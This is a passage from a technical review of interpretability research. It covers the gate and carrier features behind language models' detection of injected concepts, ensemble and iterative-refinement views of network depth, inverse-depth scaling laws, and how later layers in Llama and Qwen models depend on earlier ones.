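Macar and colleagues used transcoders to look inside the MLPs and found two groups of features. One group, the gate features, promotes the answer "No". Gate features are typically most active when nothing is injected, and they weaken as the injected vector gets stronger, whether the researcher adds or subtracts it. A plot of their activity against injection strength therefore looks like an upside-down V. In ordinary text, the top-ranked gate, in layer 45, responds to words that come just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no".

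Evidence carriers become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to terms from a particular subject, such as geology when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and informal transitions whatever the concept. Carriers are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection, and the gates are in layers 45 to 61.

In the proposed circuit, the injected vector activates many carriers, which write directions that lower the gates' activation. The gates then push less strongly toward "No", and the model can answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different carriers, but these act on the same gates. A comment on *mechanisms of introspective awareness*, a LessWrong summary of the work, points out that the head Frank found in the refusal circuit of Qwen3-8B works in the opposite way, because it is inactive by default and responds when sensitive content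 appears.

The main evidence comes from interventions on detection. In the table, "reset" means setting a component to the value it has without an injection, and "copy" means putting its value from an injected run into a clean one.

| Intervention | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the layer-45 MLP | 39.0% | 24.2% |
| Reset the top gates (fewer than 200) | 39.5% | 10.1% |
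| Reset 441,000 carriers | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Copy the top gates into clean runs | 0% | 25.1% at most |
| Copy all carriers into clean runs | 0% | about 10.5% |

The researchers call the resets ablations, which can be confusing in the case of the gates, because resetting a gate switches it back on. The model then returns to its default answer, "No".

Resetting the gates removes about three-quarters of detection. No small set of carriers is necessary or sufficient. Resetting the top-ranked carriers has a modest effect, and the detection rate falls gradually as more are reset, into the hundreds of thousands. Even all the carriers together produce little detection in a clean run. Either the gates depend on inputs that the list of carriers omits, or the transcoders capture the carriers' joint effect poorly.

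The researchers also tested the link between the two groups directly by resetting all the carriers that feed the top-ranked gate while the injection was at full strength. For six example concepts, this raised the gate's activity from roughly 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting only the top 5% of carriers produced a substantial rise, while resetting features with only a weak connection to the gate had almost no effect. Two other gates showed the same pattern.

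### What the selection built in

These results depend on how the researchers chose the features. They scored each transcoder feature by direct logit attribution, using the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit, and took the 200 features with the most negative scores as gate candidates. A feature counted as a carrier only if its activity rose with injection strength and correlated with both detection and identification, and the direction it wrote weakened the top gates.

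Some of the findings follow from these rules. Carriers grow with injection strength because the researchers kept only features that do. Gates favour "No" by definition, so if an injection weakens them, resetting them should make "No" more likely. The order of the layers also follows partly from the rules, because direct attribution favours late features, since early ones have more opportunity to act through other components, and a carrier has to come before the gate it feeds. In the test on the top-ranked gate, the researchers had identified the carriers by how much the gate rose without them, so the rise was expected and only its size is informative.

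Gates were not selected for the inverted V, so the pattern is a real finding. The best control used the 200 features with the most positive scores, which promote "Yes". Resetting them barely changed detection, and copying them into clean runs produced almost no detection, so a high score does not guarantee a causal effect. The control also suggests that the injection works mainly by removing a "No" rather than adding a "Yes". Choosing features using one set of concepts and testing them on another would still be better.

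The top-ranked gate also explains little about why the model detects some concepts and not others. Its activity correlates with detection at only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Resetting the carriers raised the gate's activity both for trees, which the model detects 97% of the time, and for monuments, which it never detects. Macar and colleagues suggest that poorly detected concepts don't suppress the gate enough, but the correlation is so weak that much of the difference must have other causes.

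### Why the inverted V needs two stages

A toy gate makes the proposed mechanism easier to see. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the strengths of an injected vector along two directions, and let the gate's output be

$$g = \max(0,\; 3 - |s_1| - |s_2|)$$

The output is 3 without an injection and falls as the injected vector moves away from zero in any direction. A single ordinary gate can't do this because it computes $\max(0, w \cdot s + b)$, which can't rise and then fall as the injection changes steadily in one direction.

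One-sided detectors, which each respond to only one sign of a value, can supply the missing step. One detector computes $\max(0, s_1)$ and another computes $\max(0, -s_1)$, so their sum is $|s_1|$. Two more detectors give $|s_2|$ in the same way. A second stage then subtracts all four outputs from 3 and replaces a negative result with zero. In Gemma, the carriers would be the detectors and the gate feature the second stage.

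| $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Total from the detectors | Gate output | Fall from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Either signal alone lowers the gate's output by 2, from 3 to 1. Both together lower it by 3 instead of 4, because the output cannot go below zero. So although the signals add at the gate's input, their effects on its output have an interaction term of $0 - 1 - 1 + 3 = 1$.

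An inverted V along one direction doesn't prove that there are two stages. With a single direction $s$, three gates working side by side produce exactly the same shape:

$$\max(0, s+3) - 2\max(0, s) + \max(0, s-3)$$

This trick no longer works with two directions. The toy gate shuts off at $s_1 = 3$ when $s_2$ is 0, but at $s_1 = 1$ when $s_2$ is 2. The gate is active inside a diamond, and the one-hidden-layer equation cannot reproduce the diamond's corners exactly.

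The published plots of gate activity vary the strength of only one concept at a time, so the evidence for two stages comes mainly from the carrier interventions. Injecting two concepts together and measuring the gate would be a more direct test. The toy gate probably exaggerates the effect of the floor at zero, since the top-ranked gate in Gemma was still fairly active at full injection strength. While the gate is active, two signals might add quite well even after it.

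### How much of the circuit is shallow

Parts of this circuit fit the shallow picture well. Early features write to the residual stream, and gates at least seven layers later read their output and control the answer. If the source feature is "something is unusual", it turns off the default "No" through one gating step.

However, that source feature is the sum of hundreds of thousands of weak signals, not the output of any single component. Most of these signals carry little information on their own. If the circuit starts from the injected concept, it has at least two nonlinear stages, because the carriers have to respond before the gates can combine them. A search for one strong source direction and one gate would miss most of the mechanism.

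The model may also detect injected concepts through longer paths. Macar and colleagues trained a vector that, when added at layer 29, raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without causing false reports. With this vector added, the top-ranked gate was suppressed and later layers mattered more. When the injected concept was bread, they traced a path from a food feature in layer 37 through features in layers 39 and 41, and then several others, to one in layer 60 that normally precedes affirmative answers. The vector changes the model, so this path may not matter in the unmodified model.

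### Noticing without knowing what

Naming the concept depends on a largely separate mechanism that operates later. Detection was highest when the researchers injected the vector in the middle layers, whereas identification kept improving as they moved the injection toward the end. Resetting the gates also affected identification much less than detection, lowering identification from 57.7% to 46.2%. Resetting the carriers lowered it to 38.3%, so the carriers hold some information about the concept that the gates do not need.

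Lederman and Mahowald found a similar separation in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026). When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. Wrong guesses generally had little to do with the injected concept and tended toward common, concrete and pleasant things. These guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct answers often came later.

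The researchers then stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but for injections in the later layers, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. This suggests that Qwen often names the concept only because the continuing injection pushes it toward the word. If so, detection and identification would rely on different mechanisms even when both succeed.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) shows that a model can identify an injected concept without having detected it. The study tested models that carry information forward in a recurrent state. The researchers supplied an opening that already included "Yes", so the models did not have to notice anything. Mamba-3 then ranked the injected concept first in 49 of 101 cases, and Nemotron did so in 93 of 99.

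*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), however, provides some evidence that detecting an injected concept and identifying it are linked. Across 24 versions of the prompt in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, those that improved detection tended to improve identification too (a correlation of 0.68). But two larger models showed no significant correlation, so the link may be specific to that model or to the way it responds to prompts.

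### The gate before and after post-training

The base version of Gemma, which has had no post-training to turn it into an assistant, could not do the task. It claimed to detect an injection in 42% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one. When Macar and colleagues repeated their layer-by-layer tests on it, no single MLP stood out, and the inverted V in the top-ranked gate was much weaker. They used the transcoder for the post-trained model on both versions, which might exaggerate the difference between the gates. But the layer-by-layer tests, which don't use a transcoder, also show a difference between the two versions.

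The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B published versions from several stages of training, which give a clue about when the ability appears. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good responses, the model could not tell injections from controls. It first detected injections with almost no false reports after the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better response in each pair. When the researchers ran their own version of this training, the detection rate exceeded the false-report rate by 14.4 percentage points. The gap nearly disappeared when they shuffled which response counted as better. They did not trace gates in OLMo, so these results do not show how training builds the circuit.

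### Tests in other models

A late default "No" would explain why some models seem to register an injection without reporting it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into layers 21 to 42 during an earlier turn of the conversation and stopped before asking about them. The logit lens showed no sign of detection until about layer 48. The difference between injected and clean runs peaked around layer 60, then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. With a plain prompt, the final probability of "Yes" was 0.3%. It rose to 39.9% when the prompt explained how a model could detect an injection, while false reports stayed below 1%. Lederman and Mahowald also found a raised "Yes" signal in middle layers on trials where the model then answered "No".

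If the gates promote "No" in general, suppressing them should also make a model say yes to unrelated questions. The evidence on this is mixed:

- *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the entire rise in "Yes" in the small model Llama-3.1-8B to a general shift toward affirmative answers, which also affected questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater.
- Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no shift on questions with an obvious answer, but a shift of up to 26 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong.
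- Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias on plain questions in Qwen3-235B. At one layer and strength, though, the injected model claimed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that.

In the larger models, then, a general shift toward "Yes" probably contributes to detection without explaining all of it.

The circuit may not be specific to injections either. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. Even when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, they could not reliably tell the two apart, and neither could Gemma-3-27B, the model in which Macar and colleagues traced their circuit.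 This fits a circuit that adds up many signs of something unusual, whatever their source. Nobody has yet checked whether the obsession prompts suppress the same gates.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoided both transcoders and language-model judges. They gave three models (4 to 12 billion parameters) a prompt with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one token or at none. The model had to answer with the affected token's label or "none", and the researchers read the answer directly from the logits. On average, the models picked the right token in 44 to 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten.

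In each model, one group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a position at all, and a second group of one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it reported. The researchers then replaced the first group's outputs with those from an injection at one token, and the second group's with those from an injection at another. The models named the second group's token in 38 to 40% of trials and the first group's in 3 to 5%. When the first group's outputs came from a run without an injection, giving the second group information about the position did not fully restore the reports.

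This result supports the idea that detecting a change is separate from identifying what changed. Zou and colleagues tested the heads on concepts and tokens they had not used to choose them, which reduces the worry about circular selection. The result conflicts with the finding that attention heads hardly matter in Gemma3-27B. The task probably explains part of the difference, because attention has to carry the evidence to the position where the model answers when the injection is at an earlier token. Macar and colleagues also tested heads one at a time, which could miss a group of heads that can replace one another. Zou and colleagues did not study what the MLPs do with the signal, so their heads could feed MLP gates like those in Gemma.

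Training a model to detect injections seems to produce a different mechanism. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to do this, and the best detected 95.5% of new concepts with no false reports. In Gemma 2 9B, removing attention heads made almost no difference, and no single layer stood out. The changes caused by different concepts gradually turned toward one shared direction, and their cosine with it rose from about 0.2 at layer 28 to 0.75 at layer 41.

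The formula $Av + b$ predicted the change at layer 41 from the injected vector $v$, with a cosine of 0.85 for new concepts. Adding the predicted change directly at layer 41 gave nearly the same probability of detection as the full process (0.503 against 0.502), while adding the original vector there did not. At first sight, this suggests that the layers in between do little more than apply a matrix.

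But a linear response cannot produce the constant $b$. With no injection, $v$ is zero and the change must be zero too, yet the formula predicts $b$. If $b$ is large, all injections share a response that only a nonlinear step can produce. Detection also jumped from nearly zero at strengths below 1 to over 90% at strength 2, which looks more like a threshold than a linear response. A formula fitted only to injected vectors can therefore fail to show the nonlinear gate that separates them from no injection.

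## Layers as an ensemble, from image networks to language models

The cases so far each trace a single behaviour. Other studies look at whole networks, measuring how they perform when researchers delete layers and how quickly they improve as they get deeper. This work began with image networks and led to the proposal that most layers of a language model form an ensemble, a group of predictors that do similar work and whose errors partly cancel when their outputs are added. If so, a model could benefit from having many layers without using them to carry out many steps.

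### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues trained a residual network with 110 layers, grouped into 54 blocks, to sort small photographs into ten classes. After training, they deleted one block at a time, leaving only the skip connection that carries the stream past it. Deleting a block made a noticeable difference only for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, and even then the difference was modest. They also deleted single layers from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design in which each layer replaces its input instead of adding to it. Deleting any one of them lowered the network's accuracy to chance.

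Deleting more blocks from the residual network raised its error smoothly. With ten random blocks missing, the error was around 20%, compared with about 6% for the intact network and 90% for guessing. Deleting twenty caused a severe drop in performance. Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually, even though it put some late blocks before early ones. Veit and colleagues saw this as ensemble-like, because an ensemble also gets worse gradually as it loses members.

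### Which paths carry the training signal

A network learns from the gradient, which measures how the error would respond to a small change in each weight or activation. Training computes it backwards from the output. To see which paths matter for learning, Veit and colleagues ran images forward through the whole trained network. On the way back, they sent the gradient through a random selection of blocks and along only the skip connections everywhere else. The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it had passed through.

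They then multiplied the typical gradient for each path length by the number of paths of that length. More than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

To check that longer paths were unnecessary, the researchers trained a new network with only 23 random blocks active for each batch of images. No path can then pass through more than 23 blocks, and about 99% pass through 5 to 17. The new network had an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, and the difference is not statistically significant.

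These experiments show that short paths carry the training gradient and that most blocks are redundant for the average image, but not that every behaviour the network learns is shallow. Each block contains two layers of nonlinear units, so even a path through five blocks has ten such layers, which is shallow compared with 110 layers but much deeper than a single gate.

The gradient measurement also started from a complete forward run. Blocks outside a path affect the gradient along it because they help determine which gates are open. A computation could therefore need many blocks in sequence even though small changes in the input affect the output mostly through short paths. The error rate is also a coarse measure. If a multi-step computation matters for one image in a thousand, losing it raises the error rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

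The importance of long paths may also change during training. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, analysed a simplified network in which gates open at random, independently of one another. With $p$ layers, paths of length $r$ have a weight proportional to

$$\binom{p-1}{r-1}\beta^r$$

where $\beta$ grows with the size of the network's weights. In a very deep network, the most important paths pass through a fraction $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the layers, the same expression as in the linear network described earlier. For 100 layers, this is about 9 layers when $\beta = 0.1$ and 67 when $\beta = 2$. Littwin and Wolf argue that training increases the scale of the weights, so the network becomes effectively deeper as it learns. They also note that the paths are "not a real ensemble due to obvious dependencies". However, Veit and colleagues measured a network that had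 finished training, and most of its gradient still came from short paths.

### Refining one estimate

The ensemble view leaves unexplained why later blocks still work when deleting or swapping earlier ones changes their input. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that successive blocks refine an estimate of the same features. The first block produces a rough estimate and later blocks correct it, so each feature keeps its meaning from block to block. Deleting a block makes the estimate slightly worse but leaves it in a form that the next block can use. Swapping two blocks does little harm because both take the same kind of input.

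If $a_k$ is the value of a feature after block $k$ and $A$ is the value it is approaching, the proposal requires the error $a_k - A$ to average zero over many inputs. Greff and colleagues tested this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network with four stages (runs of blocks with the same dimensions). The average error was close to zero in the first three stages, and within each stage the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In their account, the network moves to a new level of abstraction between stages. A transformer's stream has the same width throughout, so its architecture doesn't indicate where one level ends and another begins.

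Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, explained why training would favour refinement. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. If a block adds a small vector $F$ to the stream $h$, the loss changes by approximately the dot product of $F$ with the gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}(h + F) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + F \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}$$

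Training therefore pushes $F$ to point against the gradient. In four image networks, the blocks' outputs tended to point that way, most clearly in later blocks. But in two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the representation drastically, and deleting them ruined the networks' performance. These networks seem to have built new features early and refined them later.

Averaging and refinement both explain why a network can still work after some of its blocks are deleted, but they involve different circuits. Ensemble members can process the same features in parallel, whereas a refining block needs the current estimate as input, so its output depends on the blocks before it. The two also predict different benefits from depth. If each refining block halves the remaining squared error, ten blocks reduce it to about a thousandth of its starting value. Averaging ten independent estimates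 reduces the squared error only to a tenth of that of a single estimate.

### Three uses of depth in language models

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues applied similar reasoning to language models in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026). They compared three ways a model with $n$ layers might use its depth. In composition, layers build increasingly abstract features from earlier features. In smooth dynamics, each layer takes a small step along a continuous path from input to output. In ensemble averaging, layers make similar estimates whose errors partly cancel.

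| Use of depth | Expected changes to the stream | How loss should fall with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Simple inputs stop changing early; extra layers add new features | Depends on the data |
| Smooth dynamics | Small, even steps that shrink in deeper models; neighbouring steps point in similar directions | As $1/n^3$ once training has converged |
| Ensemble averaging | Small, even steps that shrink in deeper models; neighbouring steps point in unrelated directions | As $1/n$ |

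The loss of a language model measures how little probability it gives, on average, to the token that actually comes next.

To see which pattern real models follow, Liu and colleagues ran the 24-layer model Pythia-410m on two million tokens of web text and measured the angle by which each layer turned the stream. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, and most layers in between by roughly 26 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the updates were spread evenly through the middle layers. The other 0.4% stopped changing early, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average update in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated. Qwen-2.5 and OPT models gave broadly similar results.

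Liu and colleagues concluded that most layers do not work by composition, but the angles are indirect evidence. In the Dallas example, the layer that writes "Texas" and the layer that writes "Austin" could turn the stream by similar amounts in perpendicular directions, so updates in unrelated directions are compatible with composition. The shrinking updates are harder to reconcile with it, because it is not obvious why existing layers would change the stream less when new levels of abstraction are added. Still, the Pythia models differ in width as well as depth, so depth may not be the only cause of the shrinking.

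The researchers then fitted a formula to the losses of DeepMind's Chinchilla models:

$$L = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_n}{n^{\alpha_n}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + L_0$$

Here $m$ is the width of the stream, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid. They left out the 40 data points with the highest losses, most of them from early in training, and fitted the remaining 203. The depth exponent $\alpha_n$ was 1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with 1 and far from 3. The formula's typical error was 0.4%. When they excluded the first and last layers from the count, because those behave differently, the exponent was 1.1 ± 0.2.

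They also refitted the formula to 200 random resamples of the data, which gave a mean exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. This standard deviation is less than a tenth of the uncertainty in the original fit, so the apparent precision is hard to trust.

Developers also usually increase width and depth together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If every model were 64 times as wide as it is deep, the width and depth terms would both be proportional to $1/n$, and no fit could separate them. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, estimate that the best ratio for Chinchilla is about 64 and find that the Chinchilla models cluster near that value. The estimate of the depth exponent therefore depends on how far the models depart from a fixed ratio. In Farseer, another family of models, the ratio is exactly constant, so its data cannot separate the two terms.

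Liu and Gore also calculate that when a model makes the best use of its computing budget, limited training accounts for half of the avoidable loss, limited width for a third and limited depth for a sixth. Doubling only the depth would then reduce the avoidable loss by about 8%. Their fits set the exponents to the predicted values in advance, so a good fit shows that the law is compatible with the data, but not that it describes them better than other exponents would. They acknowledge that the evidence on depth from Pythia alone is less conclusive.

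### Why averaging gives an inverse-depth law

Suppose the network's layers should together add some value $T$ to one coordinate of the stream. Each of the $n$ layers makes its own estimate $T + e_i$, where the errors $e_i$ are independent, average zero and have variance $s^2$. If each layer writes $1/n$ of its estimate, the stream receives the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(T + e_i) = T + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

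The variances of independent errors add up to $ns^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves

$$\frac{ns^2}{n^2} = \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so this part of the loss is also proportional to $1/n$. Doubling the number of layers halves it. The same arithmetic explains why deleting a layer does little damage. Removing one of 40 layers leaves the total 2.5% short and its error almost unchanged in size.

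Averaging can't remove errors that the layers share. If the correlation between any two layers' errors is $c$, the variance becomes

$$s^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\right)$$

With $c = 0.2$, going from 10 to 40 layers reduces it only from $0.28s^2$ to $0.22s^2$, and no number of layers can bring it below $0.2s^2$.

If the dynamics are smooth and the layers' errors are independent, the loss is instead proportional to $1/n^3$. Each layer resembles one of the short straight lines that approximate a curve. Its step has length proportional to $1/n$, and ignoring the curvature within that step causes an error proportional to $1/n^2$. The sum of $n$ independent errors of this size is typically proportional to $\sqrt{n}/n^2$, or $n^{-3/2}$, and squaring it gives the loss.

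### Teachers and students

To check these predictions, Liu and colleagues trained residual student networks of 6 to 48 layers to reproduce the output probabilities of 128-layer teachers. The networks had MLPs but no attention. Students and teachers had the same width, so only a student's depth limited how well it could match its teacher. Some teachers used identical weights in every layer, which moved the stream along a smooth path. Others had independent random weights in each layer, so the stream moved more like a random walk.

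With the irregular teachers, the students' loss fell roughly as $1/n$. With the smooth teachers, the exponent rose to about 3 as training converged. Giving each student block a more accurate, two-part step raised the exponent to about 4 with smooth teachers but left it near 1 with irregular ones, as expected if those students were averaging. Students of irregular teachers also made even, nearly perpendicular updates that shrank with depth, much like those in language models.

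Smooth teachers also gave an exponent near 1 when their output probabilities were sharply peaked, which makes the match less decisive. Liu and colleagues attribute that exponent to incomplete training, and these students did not converge with the available compute. Language models also learn peaked probabilities. The Chinchilla formula has a separate term for limited training, but it assumes that the effects of training and depth are additive.

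Neighbouring updates were more closely aligned in the students of smooth teachers than in the other students, but they were far from parallel in both. Weakly correlated updates in a language model are therefore only modest evidence against smooth dynamics. The experiment doesn't test composition, because neither kind of teacher defined a task with an identifiable intermediate result.

### An explanation from attention

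Averaging explains the inverse-depth law only if many layers do similar work, and Liu and colleagues did not establish why they would. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this similarity to the softmax that turns attention scores into weights.

Earlier theory often replaced softmax attention with linear attention, which uses the raw scores. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) analysed linear-attention models that infer a rule from examples in their context. They found that extra layers help significantly when the statistical structure of the inputs changes between contexts. The benefit of depth in such models depends on how the data's variation is spread over different directions. When Peng and colleagues changed this spread in experiments on a simple task, the exponent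 for linear attention ranged from about 1.1 to 3.3.

They then set a harder task. Each context contained many vectors, each with a number attached. Given a new vector, the model had to find the two most similar vectors in the context and return the average of their numbers. Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. Softmax attention kept improving, with an exponent close to 1 for every kind of data they tried.

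Softmax lets a layer concentrate on the relevant vectors. But a single layer struggles to give a weight of exactly one half to each of the right two, and zero to all the others, in every context. Different layers make different mistakes, which partly cancel. Peng and colleagues express the model's squared error as

$$R_n = C_n + \frac{A_n - C_n}{n}$$

where $A_n$ is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction and $C_n$ is the average product of two different layers' errors. This is the formula for correlated errors again, with $A_n = s^2$ and $C_n = cs^2$. The identity holds for any set of averaged predictions, so it does not by itself imply an inverse-depth law. The law also requires $A_n$ and $C_n$ to settle down as layers are added, and in the experiments they did. On 10,240 new contexts, a one-layer model chose the right vectors slightly better than a 256-layer model in its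 easiest cases, but much worse in its hardest.

The main model is an ensemble by design. Every layer reads the same unchanging context, so no layer can use another's result, and each layer's contribution has a weight of $1/n$. Each layer is a one-gate circuit whose gate is its attention pattern, and adding layers adds more of these circuits.

When Peng and colleagues allowed layers to update the context, the inverse-depth trend persisted for the two-vector task but disappeared for a version that averaged the numbers of sixteen vectors. In that version, the model needed only a few layers, rather than a large ensemble, to reach a low loss, because later layers could build on information that earlier ones had mixed. Adding more layers did not help. Peng and colleagues caution that averaging through attention may be neither universal nor dominant in full language models.

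### What average loss can hide

Even if most layers average similar estimates, a model may still carry out some computations in several steps. Suppose one token in a thousand requires a chain of three steps, and a model without that chain has a loss 5 units higher on those tokens. Its average loss is then only 0.005 higher. If the average loss is 2.5, the Chinchilla formula's typical error of 0.4% is 0.01, twice the effect of losing the chain.

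Multi-step computation could even be common without changing the depth exponent. Suppose a computation has $G$ steps, the model divides its $n$ layers equally among them, and the layers within each group average their estimates. Each group has $n/G$ layers, so its error variance is $Gs^2/n$. If the errors of the $G$ steps are independent and pass through unchanged, the total variance is

$$G \times \frac{Gs^2}{n} = \frac{G^2s^2}{n}$$

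Two steps give four times the error of one step, but the error still halves when the number of layers doubles. An exponent of 1 therefore does not indicate the number of steps.

Liu and colleagues accept a version of this possibility, suggesting that layers may form groups with different functions and that deeper models have larger groups. To illustrate, they gave Pythia-12b the text "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored the stream at one layer and token position at a time. This brought back the prediction at the subject's tokens in an earlier group of layers and at "downtown" in a later group. They infer that the earlier group retrieves facts about the Space Needle and the later one extracts "Seattle". Published results for three other models suggest that such groups span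 a similar share of the layers in models of different depths.

This result comes from a single prompt in a single model. The researchers tried six Pythia models, but the other five gave "Seattle" a negligible probability even without the noise. They also interpret the breadth of each group, and the variation within it, as signs that its layers do redundant work. But restoring the stream at one layer also restores what earlier layers wrote there, so a single early write that stayed in the stream could also produce a broad group. Patching the output of each layer separately would be a better test of redundancy.

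Deleting layers from language models gives more direct evidence that some layers are hard to replace. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. Summarisation was fairly robust, but removing particular layers made the models much worse at solving maths problems and writing code. Removing layer 23 from Qwen-2.5-7B led to many more unbalanced parentheses.

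Removing layers damaged arithmetic even when the model did not write out its reasoning. Without some of the layers near its middle, Llama-3.1-8B was much worse at giving the first token of the answer to questions like "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" Further training only partly repaired a model that had lost several layers. One such Llama model solved 0.9% of a set of maths word problems, and training on similar problems raised this to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the original.

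Tests of general knowledge can miss this kind of damage. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that removing layers from Qwen3-8B only gradually lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. But with two or three layers missing, the model no longer benefited much from writing longer chains of reasoning on hard maths and science questions. Small errors that accumulate over a long text may explain part of this loss. If damage adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, only 37% of 1,000-token solutions will contain no such mistake.

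The arithmetic test avoids this problem because it needs only one token. It shows that the missing layer did something the others could not replace, but not that it was part of a long chain. A layer that contained the only gate for a one-step behaviour would be just as hard to replace. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to check whether later layers use what the layer wrote.

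## How much Llama and Qwen models build on their earlier layers

Csordás and colleagues tested whether later layers use the outputs of earlier layers. They mainly tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 80 layers, and repeated the tests on other Llama and Qwen models. The NeurIPS version of their paper added OLMo 2. In most of these models, layers in the first half strongly affect later ones, while layers in the second half adjust the prediction largely independently of one another.

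### The size of each layer's write

The simplest measurement compares the length of what a layer adds with the length of the stream it receives:

$$\frac{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}$$

In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio is fairly steady through the first half of the network and drops sharply near the middle, especially for attention. It rises again only in the last few layers.

Some decline in the ratio is expected, because the residual stream grows as layers add to it. Later layers could compensate by learning larger weights, but most developers train with weight decay, which penalises large weights. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) attributes the weak influence of late layers to this combination. But steady growth would explain a gradual decline better than a sudden drop. The ratio is more stable in the Qwen 3 models, and in Qwen 3 32B the late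 layers contribute more than the early ones.

Through much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, layers write partly against the existing residual stream, which suggests that they erase features. After the middle, they write partly along it, which suggests that they strengthen existing features. Csordás and colleagues caution that superposition complicates this reading, and that a layer can write new features while it erases or strengthens old ones.

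Small writes make the streams at different layers similar, but this similarity is poor evidence that layers are unused. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) defines a score equal to one divided by the average similarity between the streams at all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself, which has a similarity of 1. The score is $L$ if the streams at all $L$ layers are unrelated, and 1 if they are identical.

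Now suppose that every layer writes something entirely new, and that all the writes are equally large. The stream after layer 40 still contains everything that was there after layer 20, so the two have a similarity of 20/40. Averaging such fractions over all pairs gives a score of

$$\frac{2L}{L+1}$$

The reference value is 1.98 for 80 layers and stays below 2 at any depth. Fifteen of the sixteen models that Gahtan and colleagues measured, including Qwen3.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 20 to 44% below it. Correlated writes explain most of the gap. The low scores therefore result largely from addition and correlation, and don't indicate how many layers a model needs.

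### Skipping one layer

To test whether layers depend on one another, Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt and recorded the stream at every layer. They then ran the same text without layer $s$, letting all later layers respond. If $\bar{h}$ is the stream in the second run, the relative change in what a later layer $l$ writes is

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}$$

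A value of 0 means that layer $l$'s write is unchanged, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as the original write. Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the writes of later layers considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the output probabilities about as much as skipping one in the first half.

In a second version of the test, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Apart from a few layers at the top, the second half of the network had almost no effect on the computation at later tokens. It also affected the predictions at those tokens much less than the first half did. The 8B and 405B Llama models showed the same pattern, as did an instruction-tuned version of the 70B model, but the pattern was weaker in Qwen 3.

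Part of this difference comes from the architecture. Information written at layer 70 can reach another token only through attention in the ten layers above it, whereas information written at layer 10 can do so through any of 70 layers. The test also keeps the text fixed, but in ordinary use, a late layer that changes which word the model produces will affect everything the model writes afterwards.

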